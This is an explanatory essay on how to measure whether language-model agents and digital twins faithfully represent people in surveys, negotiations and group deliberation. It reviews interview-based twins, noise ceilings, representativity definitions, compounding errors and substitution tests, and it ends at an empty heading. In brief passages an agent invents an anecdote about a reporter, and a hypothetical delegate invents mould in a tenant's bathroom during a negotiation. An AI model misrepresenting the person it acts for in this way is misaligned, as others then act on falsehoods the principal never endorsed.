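# Measuring whether language-model agents faithfully represent people in multi-party interaction

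## What does it mean for an agent to stand in for a person?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, chooses what to say or do over several steps. Most agents do tasks such as writing software or booking flights, but some stand in for a particular person. A researcher might build one to learn how that person would answer a survey or vote on a proposal without having to ask them. The person might want an agent to attend a meeting or negotiate on their behalf. In both cases, someone has to check that the agent represents the person faithfully. The largest checks so far compare the agent's answers to a questionnaire with the person's own.

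In an invented example, Ruth, Omar, Joan and Pavel are tenants in the same building. Their landlord wants to raise the rent by 8%, and they meet online to agree on a joint reply. Ruth has to work that evening, so an agent joins in her place.

The text that makes the model act as Ruth is its persona. A persona can be thin (her age, her job, how she votes) or thick (the transcript of a long interview, her answers to hundreds of survey questions, her old emails). An agent built from Ruth's own data to behave as she would is a digital twin. No set of inputs captures a whole person, so *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) calls every twin "by design a lossy representation". When the agent takes Ruth's place in a real or simulated meeting of the tenants, it is a digital representative. If Ruth has also given it authority, so that its agreement to a 5% rise counts as hers, it is her delegate and she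 is its principal. The mechanism is the procedure, such as a majority vote, that turns the four tenants' contributions into one reply.

A delegate does not have to be a twin of the person it represents. Ruth could give a generic agent one instruction, "nothing above 4%", and it would be her delegate even though it doesn't resemble her.

### Simulating Ruth and acting for Ruth

The Stanford HAI policy brief *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025) separates agents that do things for people, such as making payments, from agents that simulate people so that researchers can ask "what if" questions. Joon Sung Park, who led the research behind the brief, compared the second kind to a good friend or a therapist who can predict your answers. He told Stanford HAI that the model tries to "role-play as the person it just interviewed". Being able to predict someone's answers does not confer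 the right to answer for them. But the two uses are converging. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) lists negotiating, working and dating on someone's behalf among the applications that make digital twins attractive.

Simulating a person and acting as their delegate call for different standards. Suppose Ruth hates conflict and would give way as soon as Pavel got cross. A good simulation of her would give way too, but she may have sent a delegate to avoid doing that. Predicting what Ruth would do, saying things she later accepts as her own (endorsement), and getting her a better rent are three separate achievements. Questionnaire studies provide evidence about the first.

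The consequences of a mistake also depend on whether an agent represents an individual or helps to match a population. A researcher with a thousand simulated tenants can tolerate an inaccurate simulation of Ruth if the errors cancel out across the sample, but the real Ruth has to pay the rent her delegate agreed to. Suppose Ruth and Omar would vote to accept a rent rise and Joan and Pavel would vote to refuse it, but all four agents vote the other way. The simulated vote still splits two against two, as the real one would, even though every agent has misrepresented its tenant.

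*Generative Agents* (2023), an early study of simulated people, tested whether agents behaved believably rather than aiming at either target. It put 25 agents in a simulated town called Smallville for two days of game time and tracked, among other things, whether news of a Valentine's Day party spread among them. The residents were invented characters, so there were no human originals to compare them with.

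### Interviewing a thousand people

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to copy real individuals. The researchers recruited 1,052 US adults, and an AI interviewed each of them by voice for about two hours, starting with "tell me the story of your life" and moving on to family, work, health, money and politics. The participants then completed the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and a personality test, played five economic games for real money, and took part in five published experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

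To build an agent, the researchers put material about a participant into a language model's prompt and instructed the model to imitate that person. Some agents got only demographic facts, some a short paragraph in which the participant described themselves, some the interview, some the participant's other survey answers, and some both the interview and the survey answers.

The paper first appeared in 2024 as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, which reported that interview agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o reproduced survey answers "85% as accurately" as participants reproduced their own. People still quote that figure, but the latest version, revised in 2026, reports 83% for the same kind of agent on GPT-4o and 88% on a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The drop from 85% to 83% is probably because the researchers removed 27 survey questions that nearly duplicated something the interviewer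 asked. Restoring them raises the raw score of the newer interview agents by about three points.

### The noise ceiling

Each of those percentages is an agent's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency. People in this study repeated their own survey answers 79.5% of the time after two weeks. It would be unfair to expect an agent to predict answers that the person cannot repeat, so researchers treat this consistency as a noise ceiling, the best score to expect. The best agents that ran on Claude Opus 5.5 without extra training matched 72.8% of answers, for a ratio of 0.92 (72.8 / 79.5).

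| What the agent had to go on | Answers that match the person's | Share of the noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.77 |
| Self-written paragraph | 59.7% | 0.76 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.88 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.88 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 |

An agent at 0.92 of the ceiling gets more than one question in four wrong, because 0.92 is a fraction of the ceiling, not the share of Ruth's answers it matches. The two are easy to confuse. In Scientific American's *I Gave My Personality to an AI Agent. Here’s What Happened Next*, a reporter who had been questioned by the same AI interviewer wrote that people's answers and their agents' were "85 percent identical". On the current scoring, the raw match for GPT-4o interview agents is 65.6%.

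The scale also starts high. Predicting the sample's most common answer to each question for all 1,052 participants matches 59.3% of their answers, which is already 0.75 of the ceiling set by participants' own consistency. Adding demographic facts raises the match by about one point. The best agents score 13.5 points above the 59.3% baseline, about two thirds of the 20.2 points between it and the ceiling. Most of this gain remained when 80% of the transcript was removed at random, with interview agents still matching 67.1% of answers.

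An agent can also score above the ceiling. Suppose Ruth, asked whether she favours a cap on rents, says yes nine times out of ten, depending on her mood. Her answers on two separate days will match 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1). An agent that always says yes matches her 90% of the time, which is above that ceiling, even though it doesn't reproduce her wavering. Real agents also tend to be more consistent than the people they represent. When Park and colleagues ran the combined agents twice for 200 participants, the agents repeated 95% of their survey answers, while the participants repeated 80% of theirs.

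### Right answers, wrong crowd

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used questionnaires instead of an interview. Its 2,058 US participants answered 500 questions over three sessions, and a fourth session repeated 88 of them. The researchers built each twin from some of a person's answers and tested it on held-back answers to classic experiments on judgment biases and a set of shopping decisions. They scored yes-or-no questions by whether the twin's answer matched the person's. For numerical questions, accuracy was 1 minus the difference between the two answers as a fraction of the scale's range, so a close answer still scored high.

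The twins scored 71.72% and the people themselves scored 81.72% when retested, a ratio of almost 88%. Random guessing scored 59.17% because the scoring gave a lot of partial credit.

Some of the twins' errors leaned in one direction, so polling twins instead of people would give a wrong picture of national opinion. The researchers described a hypothetical vaccine that carried a 5% risk of death and protected against a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it. About 45% of the people refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of the twins. About 45% of the people supported more deportations, while 74% of the twins opposed them.

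The agents in the interview study have a milder version of the problem. Park and colleagues warn that accuracy for individuals does not guarantee fidelity for a population. Even their combined agents' answers varied less than people's, with a standard deviation 0.87 times the human one. The agents' answers to different survey items were also more strongly correlated, with an average correlation strength of 0.21 between two items, compared with 0.12 among people. Four simulated tenants would probably disagree less than the real four, and in more predictable ways.

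### High accuracy and low correlation

For a harder test, Peng and colleagues then invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how likely someone was to share a given article or apply for a given job, and put the same questions to the twins. This time each twin had the person's answers to all 500 questions. Average accuracy, again scored by distance, was 0.748. Twins that had only demographic facts scored 0.746, a negligible difference. The model with no information about anyone scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

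The researchers also tested whether the twins' answers reflected differences between people. For each outcome, they correlated the twins' answers with the humans' answers across participants. A correlation near 1 would mean that people who scored higher than others had twins that did too. The average correlation was 0.197, compared with 0.145 for the demographic twins and 0.080 for the bare model, so the 500 answers did help here, though all three correlations were low.

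An agent can do well on the first measure and fail the second. Suppose the four tenants rate the statement "this rent rise is unfair" from 1 to 7, rate it again two weeks later, and have their agents rate it too.

| | First answer | Two weeks later | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Omar | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Joan | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Pavel | 7 | 6 | 6 |

Each agent's answer is one point off its tenant's on a scale that spans six points, so accuracy is 1 minus 1/6, or 0.83. When the tenants answer again, they are half a point off their own first answers on average, which makes the noise ceiling 0.92 and normalised accuracy 0.91. But the correlation between agents and tenants is zero, compared with 0.5 between the tenants' first and second answers. Ruth minds the rent rise least and Pavel minds it most, yet their agents give the same answer. Accuracy can still be high because all the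 tenants dislike the rise, so an agent that also dislikes it can be close to every tenant's answer.

Twins can also get better at ranking people without becoming more accurate. Peng and colleagues describe two people of similar background who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. Their demographic twins both give a rating of 3, while their full twins give 3 and 5. Every twin is one point off, so accuracy is the same, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order.

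A correlation can also overstate how well an agent represents a person, depending on whether it is computed across questions or across people. Correlating one person's answers with the agent's over many questions mostly rewards the agent for predicting which questions draw high answers from nearly everyone. In the economic games, the combined agents that Park and colleagues built reach 0.45 by this method. Across people within each game, the correlation drops to 0.11, compared with 0.44 when people repeat the games themselves. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found the same gap when they rebuilt the Twin-2K-500 twins with other models. Overall accuracy was 68 to 72% and correlations within a person were medium to large, but correlations across people mostly stayed below 0.30.

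There is still evidence that agents can distinguish individuals. On survey items with ordered answers, the combined interview-and-survey agents correlate with participants at 0.64 across people, compared with 0.76 for participants' own repeated answers. (This is a latent correlation, which estimates the link between the attitudes underlying the answers and tends to be higher than an ordinary correlation.) Those agents also agreed with the person 73% of the time and with a version of the model that had no information about anyone 64% of the time. In contrast, Peng and colleagues had found that full twins were closer to the bare model than to the human.

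The newer model may account for some of the difference, but the questions probably account for more. The survey and the interview both cover politics, religion and family, and by the researchers' count, the interview transcript states or implies the answers to 41% of the survey items. The 19 new studies covered topics that were barely present in the twins' data. Even a conventional statistical model stayed below a correlation of 0.29 when given the same personal data and up to 650 other participants' answers to the question being predicted. The personal data therefore lacked much of the information that distinguished people on those questions.

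For Ruth's agent, these results are mixed. It can probably state her views on landlords. But the economic games are the part of these studies closest to a negotiation, because a player's earnings depend on someone else, and there the detailed personas didn't help. The combined agents' predictions of people's choices were off by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, while guessing the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28. The paper reports this failure plainly, though three of its authors have since founded Simile, a company that sells such simulations.

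### What a questionnaire leaves out

Survey respondents answer each question on its own, and nobody replies to them. Even in the games, players make single choices with no conversation. In the tenants' meeting, Ruth's third remark is a reply to Omar's second, so no list of her opinions would contain it.

Survey respondents are also asked to answer every item, whereas people in meetings often say nothing. Ruth might stay quiet for twenty minutes and speak only when Joan suggests withholding the rent. An agent that had all of Ruth's opinions but lacked her reticence would behave differently from her in the meeting.

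A questionnaire can establish that Ruth would accept a rent increase of at most 4%, but not whether she would open the bargaining at zero, how soon she would move from her opening offer, or whether she would accept another percentage point in exchange for a new boiler. It also cannot establish whether Omar's argument would persuade her, or whether her way of putting things would persuade him.

The largest gap concerns mistakes. An agent's wrong answer to one survey question doesn't change the next question, but a mistake in a conversation becomes part of what everyone responds to. When the Scientific American reporter asked his agent about an embarrassing moment, it made up a college party where he lost his balance while dancing and fell onto a table of snacks. That invention was merely amusing in an interview, but in a negotiation other people may act on it. Suppose Ruth's agent, pressed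 for a reason to refuse the rent rise, invents mould in her bathroom. Omar says he has some too, Pavel proposes that they demand repairs instead of a lower rent, and the agent now has to respond to a proposal that the real Ruth would never have prompted.

Or the mistake may not change the result, because the other three had already decided to refuse and would have outvoted her. An agent can therefore make Ruth's choices at nearly every turn and still change the group's decision, or misrepresent her badly without changing it. Conditional fidelity (whether the agent chooses as she would, given the same conversation so far) and outcome fidelity (whether the meeting ends as it would have with her in it) need separate tests.

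## How do conditional fidelity and outcome fidelity differ?

Comparing conditional fidelity with outcome fidelity requires a description of a meeting that covers both the individual choices and the final result. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025; first presented at a workshop in 2023) provides one. The researchers wanted designers to be able to test a mediator or a voting rule on simulated people before using it on real ones, so they had to decide when a simulated participant is good enough. They don't advocate sending agents to decide things in people's place, but their definitions also fit agents that do.

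### The meeting in symbols

| Symbol | Name | In the tenants' meeting |
|---|---|---|
| N | Participants | Ruth, Omar, Joan and Pavel |
| x | State | The history: everything said so far |
| uᵢ | Action | What participant i says next |
| πᵢ | Behaviour | The probability of each thing i might say, given x |
| τ | Mechanism | Whatever turns the current state and remarks into the next state |
| ω | Outcome | The final state, here the joint reply to the landlord |
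| θᵢ | Type | Participant i's preferences among replies |
| gᵢ(ω, θᵢ) | Payoff | How good the reply is for i, given those preferences |

Ruth's behaviour is a set of probabilities because she might not say the same thing twice in the same position. A profile, π, combines everyone's behaviour. When the tenants meet under mechanism τ, each possible reply to the landlord has some probability, and f(π, τ) is the distribution over those replies.

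The mechanism includes everything that happens between one round of remarks and the next, as well as any voting rule. In the paper's case study, three to five people each write an opinion on a political question, a language model drafts a consensus statement, the people criticise the draft, and the model revises it. The people never read each other's words, so they influence each other only through the model's drafts. The tenants' mechanism adds each remark to a shared record, which the tenants read, and counts the votes at the end.

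Replacing Ruth with her agent gives a new profile, ρ, which differs from π only in Ruth's part. The agent has conditional fidelity to the extent that ρ and π give similar probabilities for Ruth's next remark after the same history. It has outcome fidelity to the extent that f(ρ, τ) resembles f(π, τ).

### Three kinds of equivalence

Jarrett and colleagues define three senses in which ρ could be equivalent to π. The names here are descriptive labels.

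1. Cloning: ρ(u | x) = π(u | x) for every state x and every set of remarks u. The agent makes the same choices with the same probabilities everywhere.
2. One-step equivalence: take any function Q that gives a score to a state and the remarks made in it. Starting from x and u, let the mechanism produce the next state x′, let the participants respond with u′, and average Q(x′, u′). The average is the same under ρ and π for every starting point, mechanism and scoring function under consideration.
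3. Payoff equivalence: run the meeting to its end. Expected payoffs are the same under ρ and π for every mechanism and payoff function under consideration.

The idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) argued that a program's internal model of its environment can omit details as long as it gives the right values when the program uses it to plan. Grimm and colleagues compared models of an environment by trying them with a set of behaviours. Jarrett and colleagues reverse this by comparing behaviours across a set of mechanisms.

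The three kinds are nested. Every clone is one-step equivalent, because the same choices produce the same averages. Every one-step equivalent profile is payoff equivalent if the set of scoring functions is closed, meaning that averaging any function in the set over a step gives another function in the set. This is because you can then use the expected payoff after the last exchange as the score for the exchange before it, and work backwards to the start of the meeting.

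However, payoff equivalence does not imply one-step equivalence. Suppose each remark has a substance and a style, and payoffs depend only on the substance. Ruth's agent chooses the substance with exactly her probabilities but opens every message with "Hi all", which Ruth does only sometimes. Everyone's expected payoff at the end is unchanged, so the agent is payoff equivalent. But if a scoring function gives one point whenever the next message does not open with "Hi all", Ruth's average score is above zero and the agent's is zero. The agent is therefore neither one-step equivalent nor a clone. The proof in the paper uses the same construction.

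Jarrett and colleagues conclude that payoff equivalence is the best definition of representation. Real agents will never achieve it exactly, so they also define a measure of how far a profile falls short. With M for the set of mechanisms under consideration and G for the set of payoff functions, it is

Representativity(π, ρ) = the maximum, over every τ in M and g in G, of L(E[g(ω)] under f(π, τ), E[g(ω)] under f(ρ, τ)).

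E[g(ω)] is the list of the participants' expected payoffs, and L is any measure of the difference between two such lists. The name "representativity" is misleading because it measures discrepancy, so zero is perfect and a higher number means a worse representative. It takes the maximum discrepancy, so an agent is scored on its result under the least favourable combination of mechanism and payoff.

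### Is matching choices too strong or too weak?

Jarrett and colleagues say that matching choices, as a test of a representative, is both "too strong" and "too weak". It is too strong because it counts differences that change nothing, like the "Hi all". They would require agents to match only the relevant part of an utterance if they could separate it from the rest, but they concede that the separation is seldom apparent. Which part is relevant also depends on the meeting. Ruth might call an 8% rise "daylight robbery" where her agent calls it "above my budget". In a secret ballot, this difference disappears. In a live discussion, the wording can matter, because Pavel may get angry at the landlord after reading one phrase but not the other.

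They call conditional fidelity too weak because small discrepancies in single choices can compound over an interaction. This objection applies only when the match is inexact. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Cascade*, write the probability of a whole interaction as the probability of the opening situation multiplied, for each round, by the probability of what the participants do given the full history and the probability of what happens next given what they did. If the agent has exactly Ruth's probabilities after every history that can arise, none of these factors changes when it replaces her, so every possible meeting and every outcome is as likely as before.

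The history has to include everything Ruth would have reacted to. If Omar sends her a private message during the meeting and the agent never receives it, the agent can't match her.

So the complaint applies to every real agent, because real agents match only approximately and only on the histories someone has tested.

An agent can match a person's overall rates of behaviour without matching her responses to a particular history. Zheng and colleagues give an example in which two people each choose 0 or 1 at random, then choose again. The first person always repeats their choice. When the second person can't see that choice, both the human and the model simulating them repeat their own. When they can see it, the human copies it and the model chooses the opposite. Everyone chooses 1 half the time in both rounds and both conditions, so a tally of choices would show a perfect match. But seeing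 the first person's choice raises the chance that the two end up agreeing from 50% to 100% for the human, and lowers it from 50% to 0% for the model.

### How errors compound

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic result on how mistakes compound when a program learns from demonstrations to copy an expert, such as a driver. Suppose the program makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations that the expert gets into. Over T steps, the expected number of mistakes can be as high as T²ε, rather than the εT expected if mistakes did not compound. This is because one mistake may put the program in a situation that the expert never got into, where it has learned nothing about what to do and may go on making mistakes until the end. With a 1% error rate and 20 steps, that is 4 mistakes instead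 of 0.2.

That is an upper limit. Ross and colleagues also cite a sequence-prediction task with an exact formula, which gives about 1.9 mistakes for the same error rate and length. The damage is smaller still when mistakes are easy to correct. Suppose the real Ruth could take over after any bad remark by her agent and repair things within a turn or two. The harm then grows in proportion to the length of the meeting, if ε is the agent's error rate in the histories that its own remarks produce. A test on Ruth's old conversations would measure a different error rate.

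*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that growth with the square of the length can be avoided even without such repairs. The amount of demonstration data needed for a given accuracy need not grow with length if the learner is trained to give the expert's actions high probability (as language models usually are), the total payoff stays within a fixed range, and the set of behaviours the learner can express is limited enough and includes the expert's. But when the expert acts partly at random and the total payoff grows with length, the paper found that growth with the square of the length can still be unavoidable. These results offer Ruth limited reassurance, because people do act partly at random and nobody has shown that a model working from an interview transcript can express her exact behaviour.

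Current language models drift when they build on their own output. In *CTE-Bench* (2026), four models simulated a piece of software by predicting its response to each of 40 calls, using their own earlier predictions as the record of what had happened. The first error typically came at the second or third call. After ten calls, at most 9.8% of the simulations were still exact, and all four models were less accurate over the last twenty calls than over the first ten. This test is stricter than a conversation, where many different replies would work equally well, so the results show that drift occurs but not how fast it would occur in a meeting.

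Evidence about simulated people is less direct. Zheng and colleagues asked models which way the results of 30 classic social experiments went, then had the models simulate the participants. The best model scored 0.847 for getting the direction right when asked and 0.453 when simulating. It did worse on experiments with longer causal chains. Compounding errors would produce this pattern, but such experiments may also be harder to simulate for other reasons.

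### A small bias, repeated

An agent can also go wrong without reaching an unfamiliar history. Suppose the landlord makes Ruth the same offer every turn until she accepts. Each time, Ruth would accept with probability 0.05 and her agent with probability 0.10. The probability of acceptance by turn n is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ for Ruth and 1 − 0.90ⁿ for her agent.

| Turns | Ruth has accepted | Her agent has accepted | Gap in points |
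|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 5 |
| 5 | 23% | 41% | 18 |
| 10 | 40% | 65% | 25 |
| 20 | 64% | 88% | 24 |
| 50 | 92% | 99% | 7 |

The difference of 5 points per turn grows to 25 points after ten turns, then shrinks because both of them eventually accept if the negotiation is long enough. If only reaching a deal matters, the agent represents Ruth poorly in a ten-turn meeting and fairly well in a fifty-turn one. It represents her poorly in both if how long they hold out also matters, because on average it gives in after 10 turns and she gives in after 20.

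A turn-by-turn accuracy score would barely reflect the problem. In a given turn, Ruth and her agent make the same choice 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.90 plus 0.05 × 0.10). Ruth would match herself 90.5% of the time, so the agent reaches 95% of the noise ceiling. That is higher than the best agents in the interview study scored on survey questions.

Worse, the wrong agent scores higher. An agent that always refuses would match Ruth 95% of the time, well above the ceiling, even though it would never make a deal that she makes 40% of the time within ten turns. To catch this, a test has to compare probabilities rather than just count matches.

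Biases of this kind occur in practice. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in a conversation, a language model read the real history and wrote the customer's next message. Another model then labelled the real and simulated messages. Among customers who never bought, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones, and 21.9% of the real messages weighed up the purchase, compared with 40.1% of the simulated ones. For customers who did buy, the simulation was close to right.

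Chen's simulator was biased in how willing customers seemed along the way, but it did not invent purchases. It wrote only one message at a time, so the study can't show how many simulated customers would have ended up paying. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest cut its average bias to about a fifth of its original size, but it still overstated the interest of non-buyers relative to buyers by nearly as much as before. The instruction had made simulated customers less keen in general, including those who in reality went on to buy, so an average over all customers would have made it look successful.

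### The same error under different rules

Whether an error reaches the outcome depends on the mechanism. Suppose Omar, Joan and Ruth have to set a monthly payment into a repair fund. Omar wants £20, Joan wants £50 and Ruth wants £80, but Ruth's agent says £60.

| Rule | With Ruth | With her agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median (the middle figure) | £50 | £50 | none |
| Mean | £50 | £43.30 | −£6.70 |
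| Highest figure | £80 | £60 | −£20 |

The agent's conditional fidelity is the same in every row, but its outcome fidelity is perfect under the median and poor under the highest figure. Under the median, it could have said any figure from £50 upwards without changing the outcome. Outcome fidelity also depends on the person's position. If Joan's agent makes an error of the same size, saying £30 instead of £50, the median falls to £30.

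Agents' errors can also cancel out when the group combines their answers. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, analyse two people whose agents know them only in part. Each agent states a figure somewhere between what its person wants and what the AI assumes people in general want, and the group takes the mean. If the AI assumes £50, Omar wants £20 and Ruth wants £80, agents that state the midpoint will say £35 and £65. Each is wrong by £15, but the mean is £50, the same as if both had been accurate.

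If both people's preferences fall on the same side of the AI's assumption, the errors add up instead. Suppose Omar wants £70 and Ruth wants £90. Their agents say £60 and £70, so the mean falls from £80 to £65. This moves the decision from £10 to £5 away from what Omar wants, but from £10 to £25 away from what Ruth wants. Chen and colleagues prove that agents of this kind can never reduce the two people's combined loss from the decision (the sum of squared distances from what each wants), though one person may gain.

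A correct group result is therefore weak evidence about the individuals in the group. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) notes that different sets of individual rules can produce group patterns that are "statistically indistinguishable". Researchers who simulate societies have long known this as equifinality.

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeated a large human experiment on cooperation, using language models as the players. The overall level of cooperation fell and then settled, much as it had among people. But on one of the two networks, the standard deviation of individual players' cooperation rates was 0.069, compared with 0.170 among people, and the models also responded differently to what their neighbours had just done. The group-level match is also partly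 due to selection, because the researchers tried nine models and kept the one that came closest to the human average.

### What the representativity score depends on

The repair fund also shows how much the score depends on the choice of mechanisms in M. Suppose the payoff is the monthly payment. If M contains only the median, the agent that says £60 has a discrepancy of zero and counts as a perfect representative. Adding the mean to M raises the discrepancy to £6.70, and then adding the highest figure raises it to £20. Because the score is a maximum, adding mechanisms can never lower it.

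At the other extreme, if the landlord has already decided on 5% and the meeting is a formality, any agent is a perfect representative. Jarrett and colleagues found a milder version of this in one of their measures. When an agent replaced one person's critique, a language model compared the new consensus statement with the original and rated good and poor agents about the same, probably because the AI mediator tends to disregard outliers. Estimated payoffs were more sensitive, and poor agents lowered them significantly even when they replaced only one critique. Jarrett and colleagues tested only one mediator and used one model to estimate payoffs, so their results are not the worst case their formula describes.

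Comparing expected payoffs also hides differences in risk. *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand, 2023) gives an example of a choice whose true return is spread evenly between −2 and 2, and a model in which the return is always 0. The model matches the average return but not the risk. Similarly, a meeting that always settles on a 4% rise has the same average as one that ends at 0% half the time and at 8% the other half. If Ruth would have to move out at anything above 5%, it matters a great deal to her which meeting her agent brings about.

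Kastner and colleagues propose matching the whole distribution of returns. The formula from Jarrett and colleagues can do this too, if G is large enough. For example, a payoff that is 1 when the rise is 5% or less and 0 otherwise distinguishes the two meetings, because it averages 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second. If G includes every possible function of the outcome, equal averages imply equal distributions. Relying on averages is a serious weakness when a study uses a single payoff, as most practical tests would.

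Measuring outcome fidelity also requires deciding what counts as the outcome. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) used agents to simulate 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle, giving each agent one participant's answer from before the discussion. Between 24% and 57% of the human groups had reached full consensus, depending on how Shao scored them. About a fifth of the people never posted, so it was unclear whether to count them as agreeing. In the comparisons designed to reduce such problems, the rate of consensus was still 34 to 44 percentage points higher in the agent groups than in the human groups, despite the same starting answers.

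The score compares the agent's result with the one Ruth would have got herself, which matters if she sends the agent as her delegate. If she would have given in at 7% and the agent holds out for 4%, the difference worsens the agent's score, even though Ruth is better off.

### Why more mechanisms bring you back to cloning

Every mechanism added to M adds a condition that agents must satisfy, so fewer agents pass. The agent that says £60 passes under the median. Once M includes the mean, an agent must say £80 on average to pass. Once M includes a discussion in which Pavel reacts to tone, the agent must also match Ruth's tone.

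Grimm and colleagues proved the parallel result for models of an environment. As the set of behaviours and functions that a model must get right grows, the set of acceptable models shrinks until only the true one is left. Jarrett and colleagues proved that one-step equivalence likewise reduces to cloning if M contains every possible mechanism and the scoring functions are unrestricted.

They add that payoff equivalence might still be looser than cloning at that extreme. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) found something similar for environments in *Proper Value Equivalence*. Many different models of an environment can give the right long-run values because features such as the background of an image never affect those values. But if payoffs can depend on every word and the state contains the whole history, payoff equivalence and cloning are the same here. For any history and any sentence,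 the set of all possible mechanisms includes one that brings the meeting to that history whatever anyone has said, takes one more remark from each participant and stops. Its payoff can be 1 if Ruth's last remark was that sentence and 0 otherwise. Her expected payoff is then the probability that she says that sentence after that history, so an agent that matches her expected payoff for every history and every sentence is a clone.

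An agent only needs to work under the mechanisms it will be used with, so what Ruth's agent has to get right depends on how her committee decides. If the committee takes a median, the agent only needs to know that she wants at least £50. If the committee takes a mean, the agent needs her exact figure. If the others will argue with the agent first, it also needs to capture much of how she argues.

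## What happens to a group's result when a model takes a person's place?

A substitution test replaces one or more participants in a group with agents and compares the group's result with the one the people produced. Jarrett and colleagues ran one to try out their definition of a representative, and it appears to be the first direct test of outcome fidelity. They used the AI mediator that turns the opinions and critiques of three to five people in the UK into a consensus statement.

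### The mediator

The mediator comes from the Habermas Machine project, described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained it to write statements that people who disagree could all accept. Their 5,734 participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how the full Habermas Machine works. A language model drafts a set of candidate statements, perhaps 32, from people's opinions. A second model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the candidates. The system treats these predictions as votes in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the winner. After people criticise the winner, the system repeats the process to produce a revised statement. The system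 already contains a rough stand-in for every participant, because it predicts their votes.

Jarrett and colleagues used a mediator with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is a rough measure of its size). They treated it as a black box that takes in people's words and returns a statement.

### Replacing the critiques

The researchers had records of 1,662 discussions involving 2,290 people, on questions such as whether to tax wealth above £10 million. They kept the real opinions and draft, replaced one or all of the critiques with ones written by a model, and reran the mediator's revision.

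To write a critique for someone, the model got the question, the draft, the person's opinion on that question, and the opinions and critiques they had written on other questions. When the researchers supplied demographic facts instead of this past writing, the model was much worse at predicting critiques. Supplying both was no better than supplying the writing alone.

The tested models had 1 billion or 30 billion parameters. Each was tested both off the shelf and after fine-tuning on 5,484 critiques by 1,828 people. The test used 330 other discussions with 462 other people, and no question appeared in both sets. A model's only information about a test participant therefore came from its prompt, and fine-tuning could only teach it how people in these discussions write critiques. The larger model learned this quickly, and its best version had trained on 1,280 critiques, less than a quarter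 of those available.

One participant supported a wealth tax but warned, "as I said earlier", that rich people would leave if it was too severe. The off-the-shelf small model wrote that the government's reasons were unclear and cited a figure of £45 billion. The fine-tuned small model agreed with the draft and praised its nuance. The fine-tuned large model also agreed, but added that the tax should not be so severe that people left the country. It probably got this from the participant's opinion, which was in its prompt. Ruth's agent would rarely have such an opinion to draw on, because she won't have written down her view of each proposal just before the agent responds to it.

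Jarrett and colleagues evaluated the critiques by measuring the probability each model assigned to the person's real critique, and by having PaLM 2, a much larger model, compare the agent's critique with the person's own. Fine-tuning and larger model size improved results on both measures.

### One critique or all of them

A separate model then estimated how much each replaced participant would agree with the new final statement and with the original one. Critiques from the off-the-shelf models significantly lowered estimated agreement, whether they replaced one person's critique or everyone's. Critiques from the fine-tuned models lowered it little or not at all.

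PaLM 2 also compared each new statement with the original. The ceiling was the score the original got when compared with itself. The weakest agent, the off-the-shelf small model, fell 13% short of this ceiling when it replaced one critique and 30% short when it replaced all of them. The agents all scored about the same with one critique replaced, but the fine-tuned large model did notably better than the others when all the critiques were replaced.

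The mediator tends to disregard outliers, which would explain why the choice of agent mattered so little in the first case. If one critique in four makes no sense, the mediator can still use the other three to decide what to change. When agents write all four, the mediator has no human critiques to use.

This makes replacing one person a weak test of the agent. If Ruth's real critique would have been an outlier, the mediator might have ignored it too, and an agent that misrepresented her completely would leave the statement much the same.

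The size of the 13% gap is harder to explain. One critique is between a fifth and a third of a group's critiques, so if the loss were proportional, replacing one would lower the score by between 6% and 10%. A mediator that disregards outliers should reduce the loss further. Part of the gap may not come from the agents. If PaLM 2's scores measured likeness to the original, as the paper's wording suggests, then a second run of the mediator on the same human critiques would probably have fallen short too, because it would have worded the statement differently. Comparing two such runs would have given a fairer ceiling.

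This finding is also in some tension with the later account by Tessler and colleagues, who report that the Habermas Machine gave minority views too much weight after it processed critiques. Both findings could be true if the mediator responds to a critique that fits its writer's stated opinion but doesn't respond to one that contradicts it. Neither paper tests this.

### What the experiment left out

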